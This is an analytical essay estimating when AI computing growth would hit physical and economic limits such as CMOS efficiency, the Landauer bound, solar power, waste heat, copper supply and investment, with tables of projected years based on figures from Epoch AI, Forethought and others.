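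The estimate of 5 orders of magnitude for power on Earth assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and the world's energy capture 3,000-fold. Forethought started from AI using about 0.2% of the world's electricity, or 7 gigawatts, so its limit is about 2,000 terawatts. This is just over 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Waste heat from using that much power would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling carbon dioxide, but Forethought didn't take heat into account.

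AI computing has grown about sixfold since then. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and its *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth over the past year. The stock should therefore be equivalent to about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026, which together can do 10^23 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. If chips became 40% more efficient over the year, AI data centres now need about 55 gigawatts, up from Epoch AI's figure of 30 a year ago.

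At their 8-bit limit, CMOS chips running on 1% of the sunlight could do 2 × 10^30 FLOP/s. That is 20 million times today's computing, or 7.3 orders of magnitude, so the headroom is no smaller than Forethought's total of 7. This is mostly because Forethought rounded a factor of 200 down to 2 orders of magnitude and a factor of 300,000 down to 5. Together, the two roundings dropped a factor of six, about as much headroom as the industry has used up since.

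Here are the years to each limit, first with Forethought's headroom and then with the late-2026 figures:

| Limit | Orders of magnitude left | Years at 30% a year | Years if computing doubles yearly | Years at 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: CMOS, solar power on Earth | 7 | 61 | 23 | 17 |
| Forethought: near Landauer, solar power on Earth | 11 | 97 | 37 | 27 |
| Forethought: near Landauer, all the Sun's energy | 20 | 176 | 66 | 48 |
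| Late 2026: CMOS, 1% of sunlight | 7.3 | 64 | 24 | 18 |
| Late 2026: Landauer with ordinary logic, 1% of sunlight | 10.2 | 90 | 34 | 25 |
| Late 2026: Landauer with ordinary logic, all the Sun's energy | 21.6 | 190 | 72 | 52 |

(The late-2026 rows assume that all the power reaches the chips. If other equipment went on taking 60% of it, each date in the last column would be about a year earlier.)

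The 2.6-fold rate may not last. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips began.

### Why the headroom matters so little

If the true ceiling were a million times higher than estimated, computing would need about 20 more doublings to reach it, since a million is about 2^20. That would take 20 years if computing doubled every year, 14 years if it grew 2.6-fold a year, and 53 years if it grew 30% a year.

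Forethought estimates that software would add another 12 orders of magnitude, for totals of 19, 23 and 32. Judging by the models released since, 9 is a better guess. Software improves at the same time as hardware, and at its recent pace it would use up those 9 orders of magnitude about six years before chips and power ran out. The extra room would therefore not postpone the end of growth, but each chip would be doing up to a billion times as much useful work when the economy reached the hardware limit.

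Software progress delays the limits only if people respond to it by building less hardware. If effective compute only doubled each year, hardware on Earth and software together would sustain that growth for 54 years, compared with 24 for hardware alone.

### Is there room for 10^17 virtual workers?

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth. They consider the speed of light, the conservation of energy and several limits on computing besides Landauer's, and say they can't think of a plausible way for any of these to stop growth early. Their main evidence is that computers on Earth could do 10^40 FLOP a year. If a human brain does 10^23 FLOP a year, that is enough for 10^17 virtual workers.

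This estimate relies on some generous assumptions. A rate of 10^40 FLOP a year is 3.2 × 10^32 FLOP/s. Even if chips used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would have to do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. CMOS could do that in 4-bit arithmetic, where its limit is 4.7 × 10^15, but not in 8-bit. Using all the sunlight would also leave no land or light for anything else. Covering all the land with real solar panels would supply only about 7,000 terawatts, so the chips would need to be ten times more efficient than the 4-bit CMOS limit allows.

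Doing 10^40 FLOP a year with 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would take 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, which is about 40 times what CMOS can achieve but within the Landauer limit for ordinary logic. On the same power, CMOS chips could do about 2.6 × 10^38 FLOP a year, enough for roughly 300,000 virtual workers for every person alive, or about 1,000 if a brain does 10^18 FLOP/s, the highest figure Restrepo cites. Erdil and Besiroglu's number is therefore too high for present technology, but their conclusion about computing still holds by a wide margin.

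Their case is weaker for the rest of the economy. They say the workforce could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude if every virtual worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, but this assumes using all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The heat limit allows only about a hundredfold increase in total energy use. If energy use rose in step with output, 30% annual growth would reach that limit in 18 years. If energy intensity kept falling at its recent rate of 1.1% a year, reaching the limit would take less than a year longer.

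Explosive growth would therefore have gone on for 18 years, which supports the "very unlikely" verdict. But most of the heat would come from factories, vehicles and buildings. If AI's power use also grew 30% a year, data centres alone would take 40 years to release that much heat.

### Reasons the limits could matter sooner

The table assumes that people can build power stations as fast as computing needs them. Damon Binder tests this in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power*, using US data on what each industry buys from the others. He calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work. With present technology and fossil fuels, it could roughly triple every year. With today's solar panels, it could grow at most 62% a year, because solar power takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, far longer than steel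 mills or machine shops take.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Even slower growth of 62% a year would take world energy use to the heat limit in under ten years.

Binder's own solar design would grow much faster. Its very thin panels would last one year instead of 25 and repay the energy used to make them in about ten days. After allowing for factories and transport delays, the system could double every ten days to a month. Nobody has built one, and materials would become a constraint well before the heat limit. By Binder's figures, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than today's known reserves before the system reached 100 terawatts, and more tin before it reached 500. He thinks seawater could supply the iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium.

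Faster construction makes explosive growth easier, but it also means reaching the limits sooner. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. CMOS computing on Earth is 24 doublings from its limit, so at one doubling a month it would reach that limit in two years.

Zhu and Zhu expect heat to hold AI back within decades. They argue that the Earth might absorb extra heat with little visible effect and then change abruptly, at a level well below what a simple formula predicts. If that level were a tenth of the 2,000 terawatts assumed here, AI's power use would reach it less than four years sooner at today's growth rate. Their timing is possible, but it depends much more on whether power for AI can keep nearly doubling every year than on the level at which the Earth would change.

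Nachtrieb and Smith use a slower growth rate of 15% a year for AI. In their simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. They also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. But if other electricity use grows at the 2.9% a year they report, this would happen around 2059.

Energy prices have been proposed as one of the things that could slow AI first, but electricity is too small a part of the cost of computing for price alone to slow it much. Waits for grid connections and chips are a bigger obstacle.

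Diminishing returns could limit growth more than energy does. Forethought warns that they, or regulation, could slow progress long before it reaches the physical limits. Nachtrieb and Smith cite an estimate that developers could use up the supply of good human-written training text by 2032. If more computing stopped making AI more useful, companies would stop buying it, however much energy was available. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

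### A budget in tokens

Litowitz and colleagues count tokens instead of FLOP. They estimate that a model uses about 1.8 joules per token, and they assume an annual energy supply of 326 TWh, the top of the range projected for AI in the United States in 2028. That is enough energy for 6.5 × 10^17 tokens a year. This equals 225,000 tokens per day for each person in the world, or about the length of a novel.

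One analysis estimates that in mid-2024 people were using about 125 tokens per person per day, roughly a paragraph, while the electricity AI already had could have produced 44,500. It concludes that the shortage at the time was of installed hardware, not energy.

Demand has since moved much closer to the budget. Litowitz and colleagues cite Google's 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, which is about 4,000 a day for every person on Earth, and a worldwide estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 tokens a day. The 2028 budget was 1,800 times demand in 2024 but is only 18 to 180 times the newer worldwide estimate. They cautiously assumed no efficiency gains and counted only American power, but their budget leaves nothing for training, which they say takes 30–40% of AI's electricity.

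They also calculate that today's models use 5 × 10^19 times the Landauer minimum, but that minimum counts only 12 erased bits per token, so the figure isn't comparable with Forethought's headroom. A model does about 10^12 operations per token. At the Landauer limit for ordinary logic, those operations would take about a millionth of a joule, compared with 1.8 joules today, so better hardware could improve efficiency by a factor of about two million. Getting the other 13 orders of magnitude would require producing the same text with almost no irreversible arithmetic.

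### Which limit comes first?

Suppose computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and chip efficiency 40%, so that AI's power use grows 86%. Suppose also that investment in AI keeps growing 70% a year, the recent rate at the largest cloud companies according to Epoch AI. The limits would then arrive in this order:

| Limit | Growth left | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment takes a tenth of world output | 10 times | 2031 |
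| New AI data centres need all the copper the world now uses | 17–41 times | 2031–2032 |
| AI uses as much electricity as the whole world does now | 60 times | 2033 |
| AI uses as much energy of all kinds as the whole world does now | 360 times | 2036 |
| CMOS chips reach their efficiency limit | 130–310 times | 2040–2043 |
| AI's heat warms the Earth as much as doubling carbon dioxide | 36,000 times | 2043 |

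On these assumptions, investment is the first limit to bind. No physical limit stops investment from exceeding a tenth of world output, but it could hardly keep growing 70% a year for long after that unless the economy were also growing very fast. Epoch AI points out that computing would still increase for years if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. The increase would be less than 2.6-fold a year, however.

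The copper row uses Litowitz and colleagues' figure of 27 to 66 tons per megawatt of data-centre capacity. A new copper mine takes 15 to 20 years from discovery to production, so supply can't respond quickly. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables, so a copper shortage would delay growth more than cap it.

If AI did speed up the whole economy, money would no longer be the tightest limit. With 30% growth in output and energy use, the economy would reach the heat limit around 2044, though a shortage of power stations or materials could limit growth earlier. Moving the computers into orbit would barely change that date, because most of the heat would come from the rest of the economy.

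All these dates depend more on the growth rate than on any other input. At today's growth rate, a tenfold error in the CMOS limit or the heat limit would shift the date when computing on Earth reaches the CMOS limit by two and a half years. Slowing the growth of computing from 2.6-fold a year to 30% a year would delay that date by 46 years.

Computing might never reach a physical limit if its growth keeps slowing. If its continuous growth rate halved every 12 years or faster, a decline of at least about 6% a year, computing would level off below even the CMOS limit on Earth. The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the past year, a drop of about 13% in the continuous rate. One year's change is weak evidence, especially since the tripling is a rounded figure. But if the rate fell 13% every year, computing would level off at less than a thousand times today's level, more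 than 20,000 times below the CMOS limit.
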